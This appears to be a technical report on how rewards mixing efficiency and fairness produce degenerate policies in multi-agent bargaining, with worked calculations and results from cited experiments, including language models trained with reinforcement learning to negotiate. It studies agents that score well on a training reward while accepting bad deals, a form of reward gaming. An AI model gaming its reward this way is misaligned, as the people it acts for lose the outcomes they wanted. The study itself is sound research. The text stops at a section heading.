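# Degenerate policies from rewards that combine efficiency and fairness in multi-agent reinforcement learning

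## Composite rewards and what makes a policy degenerate

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring higher rewards over time. A designer writes the formula for the reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, such as vehicles at a junction or programs that negotiate a price.

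Agents trained only on their own payoffs often share badly. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) put four self-interested agents on a small grid with one resource that only one agent could occupy at a time. The most successful agent held it for 88% of the time steps, and the least successful got essentially nothing. Designers who care about sharing therefore often write it into the reward. An efficiency term grows with what the group gets, and a fairness term grows as the agents' payoffs become more equal. A reward built from two or more such terms is called a composite reward.

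When a reward combines efficiency and fairness, the policy with the highest score can be one nobody wanted, such as accepting every offer, yielding at every encounter or keeping everyone equally poor. Whether this happens depends on the details of the reward formula.

### Two agents and ten units

In a simple bargaining game, two agents, A and B, have ten units to divide. A proposes a split, and B either accepts it or proposes another. They alternate in this way for at most ten rounds. If they agree, each receives its share; otherwise, both get nothing. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learning algorithms on a more complex game of this kind, in which the pool holds several types of item, each player has its own private values for them, and payoffs shrink by 1% with each round of bargaining.

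The formal name for such a setting is a Markov game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists its parts: a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function for each agent, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution over starting states. In the ten-unit game the state is the offer on the table plus the round number, and the actions are to accept or to make a counter-offer. A policy gives, for every state, the probability of each action. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards,

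$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t},$$

so with $\gamma = 0.99$ five units agreed after nine rounds count as $5 \times 0.99^9$, about 4.57 (own arithmetic). Every agent's return depends on every agent's policy. A high return for A may only mean that B is a pushover.

An agent's payoff is what it actually receives, here units, and its reward is the number it trains on. The two are the same in the plain game. A composite reward makes them differ, which creates a different game with possibly different solutions. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each player's reward is the sum of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The designer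 may want exactly that, but Garrido-Merchán argues that one should report it as a change to the problem, not as a trick that speeds up learning.

In bargaining, an offer is a proposed deal that takes effect if the other side accepts. An agent's reservation value is the worst deal it should accept, equal to what it gets with no deal. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation test for language models, calls this no-deal payoff the BATNA, a business-school term that stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". In the game above, it is zero for both agents. If A could instead get three units elsewhere, any split that left A with two would violate individual rationality, the condition that no agent ends up below its reservation value. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation test, gives the agent under evaluation its reservation value as a hard constraint and does not otherwise prescribe its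 behaviour.

The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that are individually rational for everyone. With A's outside option at three, it consists of the splits that give A between three and ten units. If B also had an outside option worth eight, the two reservation values would add up to eleven, more than the ten units available, so the zone would be empty and the right result would be no deal.

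When the parties bargain over a price, the zone of possible agreement is an interval. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller will not accept less than \$225,000 and the buyer will not pay more than \$235,000. Any price in between divides the whole \$10,000 surplus between them. At \$230,000 each side gains \$5,000, and at \$234,000 the seller gains \$9,000 and the buyer \$1,000 (own arithmetic). No price leaves both sides with just \$1,000, since that would require part of the surplus to be lost, for instance through delay.

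### What the measures reward

The outcomes (5,5), (9,1), and (1,1) of the ten-unit game are enough to compare the usual measures. In (1,1), the agents take one unit each and throw eight away. The table assumes that the agents always agree on the first offer. All its values are this report's own calculations.

| Measure | How to compute it | (5,5) | (9,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | sum of payoffs | 10 | 10 | 2 |
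| Agreement rate | share of games that end in a deal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | rounds until a deal (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff gap | highest minus lowest payoff | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gini index | average difference over all ordered pairs of agents, self-pairs included, divided by twice the mean | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation divided by the mean | 0 | 1.13 | 0 |
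| Jain index | (sum of payoffs)² divided by n × (sum of squared payoffs) | 1 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Worst-off payoff | lowest payoff | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Of the efficiency measures, only the total reflects the eight missing units. The agreement rate, by definition, doesn't depend on the terms of the deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines deal rate as the fraction of negotiations that reach agreement, whether or not the price leaves a party worse off than walking away. In its benchmark, 200 of the 600 product listings have no zone of possible agreement, so a pair of agents that always closed would have a perfect deal rate despite making deals they should have refused on a third of the listings. Speed has the same weakness, since an agent can settle fastest by accepting the first offer, whatever its terms.

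Total surplus ignores who gets what and how the agents reached the outcome. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that choose by explicit probability calculation) in the same trading game. The language models accepted most offers, while the Bayesian agents pushed hard for surplus and often refused, a difference that total surplus could hide.

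The gap, the Gini index, the coefficient of variation and the Jain index all give (1,1) the same perfect fairness score as (5,5). Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, designed their index to stay the same whether someone counts in dollars or cents. They rejected the variance because switching from dollars to cents multiplies it by 10,000. Their index can also be read as a percentage: if ten people out of a hundred share a sum equally and the rest get nothing, it is 0.10. But an index that ignores the unit of measurement gives one unit each the same score as five units each, because (1,1) is just (5,5) in a larger unit. This is harmless when the amount to be shared is fixed, as it mostly is in the computer networks Jain, Chiu and Hawe had in mind, but not when the agents' own behaviour determines the amount.

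(A technical trap: Jain, Chiu and Hawe show that their index equals $1/(1+CV^2)$, where $CV$ is the coefficient of variation computed with $n$ in the denominator of the variance. That version gives 0.8 for (9,1). The 1.13 in the table uses $n-1$, as Jiang and Lu do, and does not fit the identity.)

The worst-off payoff distinguishes (5,5) from (1,1), but it rates (9,1) and (1,1) equally, even though the first agent gets nine units in (9,1) and only one in (1,1). Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, count this as a violation of Pareto optimality, the requirement that a measure rank an outcome higher whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Reuel and Ma (2024), in their survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that treating everyone alike and favouring transfers from the better-off to the worse-off do not by themselves distinguish giving everyone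 nothing from giving everyone something. Making that distinction takes an explicit efficiency requirement.

### Three ways to combine the terms

The most direct combination is a weighted sum. A current instance comes from Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*. They collect each agent's accumulated payoff $z_i$ in a vector $\mathbf{Z}$ and look for the allocation policy that maximises

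$$(1-\beta)\sum_i z_i + \beta F(\mathbf{Z}),$$

where $F$ is any function that is larger for fairer distributions and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off.

The weight $\beta$ means little without the units of $F$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $F$ equal to minus the payoff gap, the payoffs (5,5), (9,1) and (1,1) score 5, 1 and 1. With the Jain index as $F$, they score 5.5, 5.3 and 1.5 (own arithmetic). Under the gap measure, moving from (9,1) to (1,1) leaves the score unchanged, even though A loses eight units and B gains nothing. Under the Jain index, inequality hardly affects the score. If the same payoffs are counted in hundredths of a unit, the total's contribution to the score grows a hundredfold while the Jain term still cannot exceed 0.5, so the Jain term becomes negligible.

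Rather than training agents on this sum, Kumar and Yeoh's framework, GIFF, uses the Q-values of agents that have already learned to maximise ordinary payoffs. These Q-values estimate the long-run return from each action. For each action, GIFF calculates how much $F$ would change if the acting agent's payoff rose by that Q-value and all other payoffs stayed the same. A central arbitrator then allocates resources using Q-values adjusted for this change. The calculation assigns a fairness gain of zero when an agent leaves a resource for a poorer agent, because its own payoff has not changed, so Kumar and Yeoh add a correction that steers well-off agents away from resources that would do more for others. They report better results than strong baselines in simulated ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation. Skipping the retraining saves a lot of work but does not change the objective,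 so the same policies remain optimal under the sum.

Jiang and Lu use a ratio. Each agent $i$ receives

$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\epsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|},$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's average payoff so far, $\bar u$ is the mean over all agents, $c$ is the largest payoff an agent can get in one step, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Efficiency sits on top, and any deviation from the mean, up or down, shrinks the result. With $c = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the three outcomes score 5, 0.56 and 1 (own arithmetic). Jiang and Lu prove that the optimal policies under this reward use the resources fully and divide them equally, provided that the agents can share the resources over time in any proportion. Under that condition (5,5) is available and wins easily. Where it is not available, the ratio prefers (1,1) to (9,1).

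The remaining option is a single welfare function, which turns all the payoffs into one number without separate terms for efficiency and fairness. The generalised Gini function sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones at least as much weight as the higher ones. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the three outcomes score 5, 3.4 and 1 (own calculation), which is the order most people would choose. The Nash product, which multiplies the payoffs, and alpha-fairness, a family of functions with an adjustable penalty for inequality, are also welfare functions of this kind.

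For two agents, the generalised Gini welfare function is also a weighted sum of efficiency and fairness. It equals the mean payoff minus the payoff gap times half the difference between the function's two weights. Those weights differ by at most one, so the coefficient on the gap is at most one half, whereas a freely chosen $\beta$ can be larger. When the coefficient is one half or less, destroying some of the richer agent's payoff can never raise the score.

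### Degenerate by reward or by learning

A policy is degenerate when it scores well on the training reward but ignores the situation it was meant to respond to or defeats the reward's purpose. For example, an agent that accepts one unit out of ten as readily as five is ignoring the offer, and agents that discard eight units to make their shares equal are defeating the purpose of the reward.

A policy that always takes the same action isn't necessarily degenerate, since accepting every offer is sensible if every offer is good. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes one offer and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses it. Each agent chose actions by $(1-\omega)$ times its estimate of its own payoff plus $\omega$ times its estimate of a fairness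 reward, which it earned whenever the two payoffs were identical. (This resembles the efficiency-plus-fairness sum, with the agent's own payoff in place of the group's total.) At $\omega = 0.5$, proposers always offered half, and responders more often than not set the lowest acceptance threshold available, 30% of the pot. Nearly every game ended in an even split. These policies are hard to judge from outcomes alone, because only lower offers would have revealed how little those responders would accept.

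As $\omega$ approached 1, responders used the low, middle and high thresholds about equally often, even though a responder with the high threshold rejects an even split and leaves both sides with zero. Rejection still earned the full fairness reward because the two payoffs were equal. The reward itself is at fault here because the unwanted behaviour is a true optimum, in this case tied with the wanted one. Neither more training nor a better algorithm will help, and where the unwanted policy is the sole optimum, a better algorithm will find it more reliably.

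Agents can also end up with a poor policy under a good reward because learning gets stuck. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents share a single reward and each picks X, Y or Z. The reward is 10 if both pick X, 6 if both pick Y and 4 if both pick Z. X with Y gives −20, and Z with either of the others gives 0. Early in training the partner is still picking at random, so X averages −3.33, Y −4.67 and Z 1.33. Independent learners therefore settle on Z and receive 4 when they could have received 10. Adjusting the weights of a composite reward would not address the cause. The remedies change how the agents learn, for example by raising estimates faster than lowering them, or by discarding some of the worst outcomes caused by a partner's random choices.

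A single experiment can show both faults. Jiang and Lu also trained agents on the group's average payoff in their one-resource grid. The agents shared the resource unequally, which the reward explains, since an average does not depend on who gets what. They also used the resource less than the self-interested agents did. The reward cannot explain this underuse, because the average is highest when the resource is never idle. Jiang and Lu attributed it to the difficulty of learning from a reward that depends on every agent's actions.

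One can tell whether the learning or the reward is at fault by comparing how the wanted and unwanted policies score on the training reward. If the wanted policy scores higher but the agents did not find it, the learning failed. If it scores the same or lower, the reward needs changing. This test is clear-cut only when all agents share one reward, because otherwise there is no single quantity to maximise. When agents have separate rewards, the test is whether any agent could increase its own reward by abandoning the wanted policy while the others keep to it.

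## Why an agent with no stake of its own accepts any offer

Suppose B trains on a composite reward in the ten-unit game, with one term for reaching a deal and one for how even the deal is. Neither term rewards B for its own share as such, so B's only reason to refuse a bad offer is that it might get a more even deal later. If waiting would lower B's expected reward by more than the extra evenness would raise it, B's best policy is to accept whatever A proposes.

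### Nine units and one unit earn the same reward

The total payoff is the same however A and B split the ten identical units, so an efficiency term based on it adds the same amount to B's reward for every split and never gives B a reason to refuse. When the agents value items differently, the term can give B a reason to refuse, because the total falls if, for example, A takes a book that only B wants.

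The fairness term does respond to the division, but only to the size of the gap. Take

$$F = 1 - \frac{|x_A - x_B|}{10},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two payoffs. $F$ is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one agent takes everything. It is 0.2 for (9,1) and also 0.2 for (1,9). The Gini index, the Jain index and the worst-off payoff have the same symmetry, since swapping the agents' names changes none of them. That is a sensible property for a measure of how fair an outcome is. But when one of the two bargainers trains on it, that agent gains nothing by turning a 9-to-1 defeat into a 9-to-1 victory, a change worth eight units to an agent that trains on its own payoff.

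A fairness term can treat the two sides differently. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) trained a program to sell a used car. Its reward was the smaller of the two sides' gains, made negative if the seller got less than its egalitarian share. In the ten-unit game, an agent with this reward would earn +1 for getting nine units and −1 for getting one (own arithmetic).

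### The concession condition

Let B receive $w_E$ for any deal plus $w_F F$ for its evenness, and let each round of delay multiply the whole reward by $d$, as a discount factor does. A makes the worst possible offer, ten units for itself and none for B, so $F = 0$. If B accepts, it earns $w_E$. If B refuses and proposes an equal split, and A accepts that in the next round, B earns $d(w_E + w_F)$. Taking the worst offer is therefore optimal when

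$$w_E(1-d) \ge d\,w_F.$$

The left side is the efficiency reward B loses by waiting a round, and the right side is the fairness reward it gains, discounted for the delay. With $d = 0.9$ and $w_E = 1$, the condition holds for $w_F$ up to about 0.111. At $w_F = 0.1$, accepting nothing earns 1 and holding out for five units earns 0.99. At $w_F = 0.2$, holding out earns 1.08 and B refuses. (All the calculations in this subsection are own arithmetic.)

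If the two weights add up to one, as in Kumar and Yeoh's sum, the condition becomes $\beta \le 1-d$, where $\beta$ is the weight on fairness. An agent with no stake of its own then gives everything away if fairness has at most 10% of the weight with $d = 0.9$, or at most 1% with $d = 0.99$. These numbers assume that a deal and an equal split each count as 1. If the designer measures efficiency in units, so that a deal counts as 10, the threshold for the ratio of the fairness weight to the efficiency weight at $d = 0.9$ rises from 0.111 to 1.11.

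Accepting is optimal over a wider range of weights when the offer is less extreme. The table gives the highest $w_F$ at which B still accepts each offer, with $d = 0.9$ and $w_E = 1$.

| Units offered to B | $F$ | B accepts while $w_F$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.2 | 0.143 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.6 | 0.333 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | any value |

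The paired entries in the first column show that raising the fairness weight does not give B a stake in the outcome. At $w_F = 0.3$, B holds out for five units whether it is offered two or eight, so its refusal of two only looks like healthy bargaining.

The calculation assumes that A would accept an equal split in the next round, which is the most favourable case for refusing. A selfish A can often do better by waiting. Suppose that A trains only on its own payoff, discounts at the same rate as B and faces no deadline. If A expects B to accept zero the next time A makes an offer, A can wait one round for all ten units, which are worth nine to it now, so it rejects anything less than nine. The best B can then get by refusing is (9,1) in the next round, for a reward of $0.9(1 + 0.2w_F)$. Accepting an offer of zero earns 1, which is at least as good until $w_F$ passes 0.556, five times the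 earlier figure.

In general, this second threshold is $w_E/(2d)$, and it behaves quite differently from the first as the loss from delay shrinks. When $d = 0.99$ and the partner would have accepted an equal split, B gives it everything only if $w_F$ is below about 0.01, so a designer might think the problem negligible. Against the selfish partner the threshold is still 0.505, because a smaller loss from delay makes A hold out for more at the same rate as it makes B more willing to wait.

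*Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) uses the name Hardliner for a strategy that always demands the maximum for itself. Refusing a Hardliner only delays the same deal, so B should accept the worst offer at any fairness weight. An agent that trains on its own payoff would also accept one unit from a partner that will never offer more. Unlike that agent, the agent with no stake also accepts one unit from partners that would have offered more. An own-payoff agent refuses one unit when it could have five in the next round, because the five are worth 4.5 after discounting.

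Talks may also break down after a refusal. If this happens with probability $q$ and earns B nothing, $d(1-q)$ replaces $d$ in the condition. With $d = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the threshold for the worst offer rises from 0.111 to about 0.235, so the risk of breakdown makes B concede more. But two payoffs of zero also count as equal, so B may still collect $w_F$ after a breakdown, which would make the threshold about 0.211.

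Whether the fairness term applies to failed talks matters most in the last round, when refusing means no deal. If the term applies only to deals, B accepts the worst offer whatever the weights. If it also applies to failed talks, B refuses the worst offer when $w_F$ exceeds $w_E$, and both agents get nothing.

Deadlines give the last proposer a great deal of power, even over agents that do have a stake. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), a fixed limit of ten turns allowed a policy of waiting until the end and then making a lopsided offer that the other agent had to accept or get nothing. The experimenters removed this advantage by drawing the limit at random between four and ten turns.

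A check for equilibrium may not catch an always-concede policy. Shea and Yu prove that when players state how much they want, any set of demands that adds up to the whole surplus is a Nash equilibrium, because a player that asks for less gets less and one that asks for more makes the deal fail. They point out that an agent could hand over the entire surplus on its final turn and still end in equilibrium.

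### How self-play hides the problem

In self-play, A has the same reward as B, so it also has no stake of its own. With any positive fairness weight, A's best opening offer is an equal split, which B accepts in the first round. Every game therefore ends in a deal as quickly as possible, with a total of ten and no payoff gap, so the pair scores perfectly on every measure in the earlier comparison of outcomes. B might accept ten other offers just as readily, but A no longer makes them.

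How B responds to a bad offer then depends mostly on early training, when A's proposals were still close to random. If the concession condition holds, B learned in that period that accepting any offer earns more reward than rejecting it. Later games contain too few bad offers to change this behavior, and accepting them isn't a mistake under the training reward.

A selfish partner tries a larger demand, B accepts, and the partner learns to demand more. B's own payoff can fall from five to zero while its training reward barely changes. With $w_E = 1$ and $w_F = 0.1$, B's training reward is 1.1 for an equal split and 1.0 for the worst split, a drop of 9% (own arithmetic). Someone who watched only the reward curve could easily mistake this drop for noise, which is one reason to test agents in cross-play.

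### Agents that trained on the joint payoff

One could test the concession condition directly by training the same agents in the same game with and without an own-payoff term, then recording which offers they accept. A limited literature search found no controlled ablation of this kind in which a reward combining efficiency and fairness produced a policy that always concedes. The condition still rests on calculation, and the closest experiments used different rewards from the one it assumes.

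Cao and colleagues studied the closest case to an agent with no stake of its own. Their agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each, and each agent had its own hidden value for each type of item. "Prosocial" agents were trained on the sum of both agents' payoffs, so a point for the partner counted the same as a point for oneself. This reward has an efficiency term but no fairness term. Because the agents value the items differently, a prosocial agent still has a reason to reject divisions that give items to the agent that values them less.

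Pairs of prosocial agents, which were trained on joint payoff, reached 99% of the highest possible joint payoff when they could exchange messages made of arbitrary symbols, against 75% for pairs of self-interested agents. They also reached 95% without communication, when neither agent could see the other's proposal and acceptance could not depend on its terms. Those games lasted 2.27 turns on average, and the second turn is the earliest on which an agent can accept. Cao and colleagues included this condition because they suspected that a crude strategy, in which one agent takes everything it values at all, might score surprisingly well. Agents can therefore achieve a high joint payoff while accepting offers blindly, at least in this game.

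In a further experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners, of which either one or five were prosocial. The experimenters then tested it against the prosocial ones. A selfish agent took between 76% and 100% of the most it could have earned, and between 95% and 100% when it could see name tags identifying its partners. An efficient division would have left it with only about two-thirds, because roughly half of the items are worth more to the other side (own arithmetic, assuming values spread evenly). The prosocial agents therefore gave up far more than efficiency required. This shows that an agent whose reward counts its partner's gains as its own does not learn to resist, even after experience with a selfish partner. Because all these agents had trained together, the result does not show how prosocial agents treat a stranger.

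Concessions were much smaller in *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018), where the prosocial agent kept a stake. Two agents negotiated over which of six clauses to include in a contract, and each clause could help or hurt either side. The selfish agent's reward was its own points. The prosocial agent was also rewarded with its own points, but only if the deal was Pareto efficient and left both sides with a positive score. It received −0.5 for any other deal, and both types received −0.5 for failing to agree.

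Pairs of prosocial agents scored 0.65 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 is the most an agent can earn. Against a selfish agent, the prosocial one scored 0.55 and its partner 0.73. Sunder and colleagues observed that the prosocial agent conceded more easily. Of the deals this mixed pair reached, 94% were efficient and positive for both, the highest share of any pairing. The extra condition in the reward therefore worked as intended, but it did not determine who got the larger share. The prosocial agent averaged about a tenth of a point less than it did with a prosocial partner. It was still far from giving everything away, as one would expect when its own score is the amount it collects.

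### Fair and selfish negotiators

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed record of fair agents meeting selfish ones. Its agents played Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players chat in English about how to divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, can score at most ten points and gets zero without a deal. The agents were small recurrent networks with a 2017 design, much weaker at language than current systems.

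For the reward, Chawla and colleagues took a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to describe how people behave in experiments:

$$U_i = x_i - a\max(0, x_j - x_i) - b\max(0, x_i - x_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's own score and $x_j$ is the partner's. The coefficient $a$ sets the penalty for being behind, and $b$ sets the penalty for being ahead. The selfish agents had $a = b = 0$, so their reward was just their own score. The fair agents had $a = b = 0.75$. This reward counts the agent's own score directly and the partner's only through the gap between them, unlike the reward in the concession condition. In the ten-unit game, a fair agent would get 3 for winning 9 to 1 and −5 for losing 9 to 1. It would prefer no deal to any share below three units (own arithmetic).

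Training had three stages. First, a model learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Next, one selfish and one fair agent trained against a fixed copy of this imitator. Finally, a new selfish agent and a new fair agent trained against each of the two agents from the second stage, which brought the total to six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three training partners. If a conversation reached 20 utterances without a deal, both sides got zero.

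The imitator itself had no stake, because it learned to produce likely replies and never trained on points. About 80% of the human conversations ended in agreement, and the imitator tended to agree whatever the terms. In one conversation it accepted two books worth nothing to it and gave up a hat worth seven points, so it scored 0 and its partner scored 8. An agent trained against such a partner has little reason to learn to compromise.

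Chawla and colleagues then ran 388 conversations for every pair of agents and about 100 between each agent and human volunteers. The table shows average points per conversation, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Agent's reward and training partner | Against its own copy | Against the selfish agent that trained with the imitator | Against people | Talks with people that ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
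| Fair, imitator | 6.65 | 4.72 | 5.99 | 5% |
| Fair, fair agent | 6.30 | 4.64 | 6.04 | 6% |
| Fair, selfish agent | 6.35 | 4.63 | 5.80 | 5% |
| Selfish, imitator | 1.07 | 1.07 | 5.58 | 20% |
| Selfish, fair agent | 0.85 | 2.20 | 5.20 | 24% |
| Selfish, selfish agent | 5.88 | 5.68 | 5.90 | 10% |

The three fair agents perform almost equally well against copies of themselves, but each lost between 1.7 and 1.9 points against the selfish agent that had trained with the imitator. That selfish agent scored 8.67 against the fair agent that had also trained with the imitator, which scored 4.72. Comparing the averages with and without failed negotiations suggests that this pair reached a deal about 99% of the time (own calculation). The fair reward at those average scores is roughly 1.8, and a failed negotiation earns zero, so accepting was the better choice even though the reward penalised the gap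 between the two scores.

Training against a selfish agent made the fair agent harder to exploit. It reached a deal in only about three-quarters of its talks with the same opponent (own arithmetic), and that opponent's average fell from 8.67 to 5.48. The fair agent's own average did not improve, at 4.63, because its better deals only made up for the failed talks.

Two of the selfish agents rarely reached a deal with copies of themselves. The one trained with the imitator did so in about one conversation in six, and the one trained with the fair agent in about one in eight (own arithmetic). Chawla and colleagues print one of these deadlocks, in which the agents had to divide one book, two hats and two balls. One agent valued each hat at three points, and the other valued each ball at three. Giving the hats to the first and the balls to the second would have earned them six points each, with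 the book left over. Instead, both insisted on the book, which was worth two points to either of them, until they ran out of turns.

People did not exploit the fair agents as the selfish agents had. The fair agents scored about as much as their human partners, and their talks rarely failed. The six agents' own scores with people did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The selfish agent that had trained against another selfish agent had the highest joint score, 12.09, and Chawla and colleagues call it the best of the six. But the best fair agent reached 11.91, and both standard errors are above 0.4, so the experiment does not show which of the two is better. The clearer result is that a selfish agent learned to compromise after training with a partner willing to leave it with nothing.

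### Varying the weight on fairness

In their ultimatum game, Zhang and colleagues varied $\omega$, the weight each agent gave to a fairness reward for equal payoffs rather than to its own payoff. The proposer could offer 30%, 50% or 80% of the pot, and the responder set its lowest acceptable offer at one of the same three levels. The results below are for a fairness reward of 0.2 and a pot of 1.

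At $\omega = 0.2$, the proposer offered half and the responder insisted on half in most games. In some, the proposer offered 30% and the responder accepted, so responders earned less than proposers on average. These results are similar to the baseline with no fairness term, in which both sides chose the even option about 85% of the time. At $\omega = 0.5$, every offer was even, and responders most often chose the lowest acceptance threshold. At $\omega = 0.8$, proposers still offered half, but most responders again insisted on half.

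Responders therefore became less demanding as fairness gained weight, and then more demanding. The first change follows from how proposers behaved. When fairness had little weight ($\omega$ below about 0.3), proposers leaned towards a low offer after a round with an even offer and a low threshold. A responder that accepted 30% thus risked getting only 30%, and insisting on half protected its income. Once fairness had enough weight to keep proposers at half regardless of the threshold, responders no longer needed a high threshold to protect their income.

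Low offers then came only from exploration, the 1% of moves that each agent made at random. If the responder accepts a stray offer of 30%, it gets 0.3 in payoff and no fairness reward. If it refuses, both agents get zero payoff, which counts as equal, so it gets the fairness reward of 0.2. In the current round alone, accepting is worth $0.3(1-\omega)$ and refusing is worth $0.2\omega$. Accepting is better at $\omega = 0.5$ (0.15 against 0.10), refusing is better at $\omega = 0.8$ (0.06 against 0.16), and the two are equal at $\omega = 0.6$ (own arithmetic). Zhang and colleagues describe the lenient responders as forgiving an occasional low offer to make sure of a deal. They also find that a larger fairness reward moves the changes to lower values of $\omega$, which fits this calculation. The later strictness may be less admirable than it looks, since refusing gives the higher reward only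 because two agents with zero payoff count as a fair outcome.

None of this is an always-concede policy in the strict sense, because for every $\omega$ below 1 the responder keeps some stake in its own payoff, and the reward has no separate term for reaching a deal. As $\omega$ approaches 1, that stake disappears and the three thresholds tie. An efficiency term would break the tie in favour of the low and middle thresholds, because the responder rejects an even offer under the high threshold but accepts it under the other two. As long as every offer is even, the term would not favour the middle threshold over the low one (own reasoning).

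Zhang and colleagues also tried a version with a selfish proposer, which trained only on its own payoff, while the responder trained on both its own payoff and fairness. When the responder put little weight on fairness, the proposer offered 30% and the responder accepted. As that weight rose, the proposer moved to offering half. A heavy enough fairness term therefore protected a responder that also valued its own payoff from a selfish proposer. But this version also changed what the proposer could observe, from both agents' last moves to only its own last offer. When fairness had no weight, that change alone eliminated equal offers, so the size of the improvement partly reflects a lower starting point.

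## How a reward for reaching agreement teaches agents to take bad deals

Agents can learn to accept bad deals even when their own payoff counts toward their reward. One cause is a reward that measures efficiency by whether a deal closes. Closing is easy to learn because accepting a single offer, at any price, earns that reward immediately. Getting a good price is harder because it takes several offers, some of which the other side will refuse, and the agent must keep comparing the price with its own limit. Language models are better at closing deals than at getting a good price even before any negotiation training. In one test by Bergemann and colleagues, a model without this training played the buyer and closed 97% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, but it captured only 23% of the surplus.

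### Buyers and sellers with private limits

In this game, a buyer and a seller haggle over one product. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and neither knows the other's limit. The seller posts a price, and then they take turns for up to ten rounds. They can chat freely, but offers, acceptances and exits are formal commands, so a program can calculate what each side gained. In about 65% of the random scenarios, the two limits leave room for a worthwhile deal. In the rest, no price satisfies both limits, so the zone of possible agreement is empty. Under the instructions, the model must work out its gain before it decides and must not accept a loss.

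Bergemann and colleagues first had five models from 2025 play 15,000 negotiations against one another. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, giving up 67% of its remaining bargaining room in each round, yet it had the lowest deal rate (86%) as well as the lowest share of the surplus (24%). OpenAI's o3 conceded most slowly as a buyer and had the highest deal rate (98%) and the highest share of the surplus (47%).

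Losses were rare overall but depended heavily on the opponent. In scenarios with no worthwhile deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum price in 2.3% of talks on average, but in 11.5% of its talks with o3.

### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

The training experiments used two open-weight Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate negotiations that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. It was then trained with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random. GPT-4.1 stayed fixed, partly because two learning agents could adapt to each other and settle into a degenerate equilibrium.

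The reward for each negotiation was

$$R = 0.5R_{\text{parsing}} + 0.5R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5R_{\text{constraints}} + R_{\text{utility}}.$$

The parsing term is the fraction of the model's messages that contain a readable command, and the execution term is the fraction of those commands that run. The constraints term measures consistency, and falls if the model accepts a worse offer than one it rejected earlier or makes an offer worse than one the opponent has already turned down. The utility term is the model's share of the surplus if there is a deal and zero if there is none. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and none of them measures fairness.

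Bergemann and colleagues tested each model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Each test used 400 scenarios where a worthwhile deal was possible and 400 where none was. The table shows the results in that order, with GPT-4.1 as the opponent. This report multiplies the deal rate by the surplus share to get the average share per negotiation, counting failed talks as zero.

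| Model and role | Deal rate where a good deal exists (%) | Share of surplus in those deals (%) | Product (%) | Losing deals where no good deal exists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70 → 86 → 70 | 22 → 41 → 20 | 16 → 35 → 14 | 0 → 0.25 → 0 |
| 8B seller | 80 → 70 → 78 | 33 → 61 → 32 | 26 → 43 → 25 | 4 → 0.5 → 4 |
| 14B buyer | 97 → 72 → 96 | 23 → 45 → 22 | 23 → 32 → 21 | no data → 0 → 0.5 |
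| 14B seller | 97 → 49 → 99 | 39 → 58 → 40 | 38 → 29 → 40 | 0 → 0.25 → 0.25 |

Imitation made the models more selective. Their share of the surplus rose by 18 to 28 percentage points, and all but the 8B buyer closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed almost all of these changes. Results followed the same pattern against o3-mini, which the models had not been trained against. In those negotiations, the 8B seller made 16 losing deals (4%) before imitation, one (0.25%) after it, and 26 (6.5%) after reinforcement learning.

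### Why a walk-away and a loss earn the same reward

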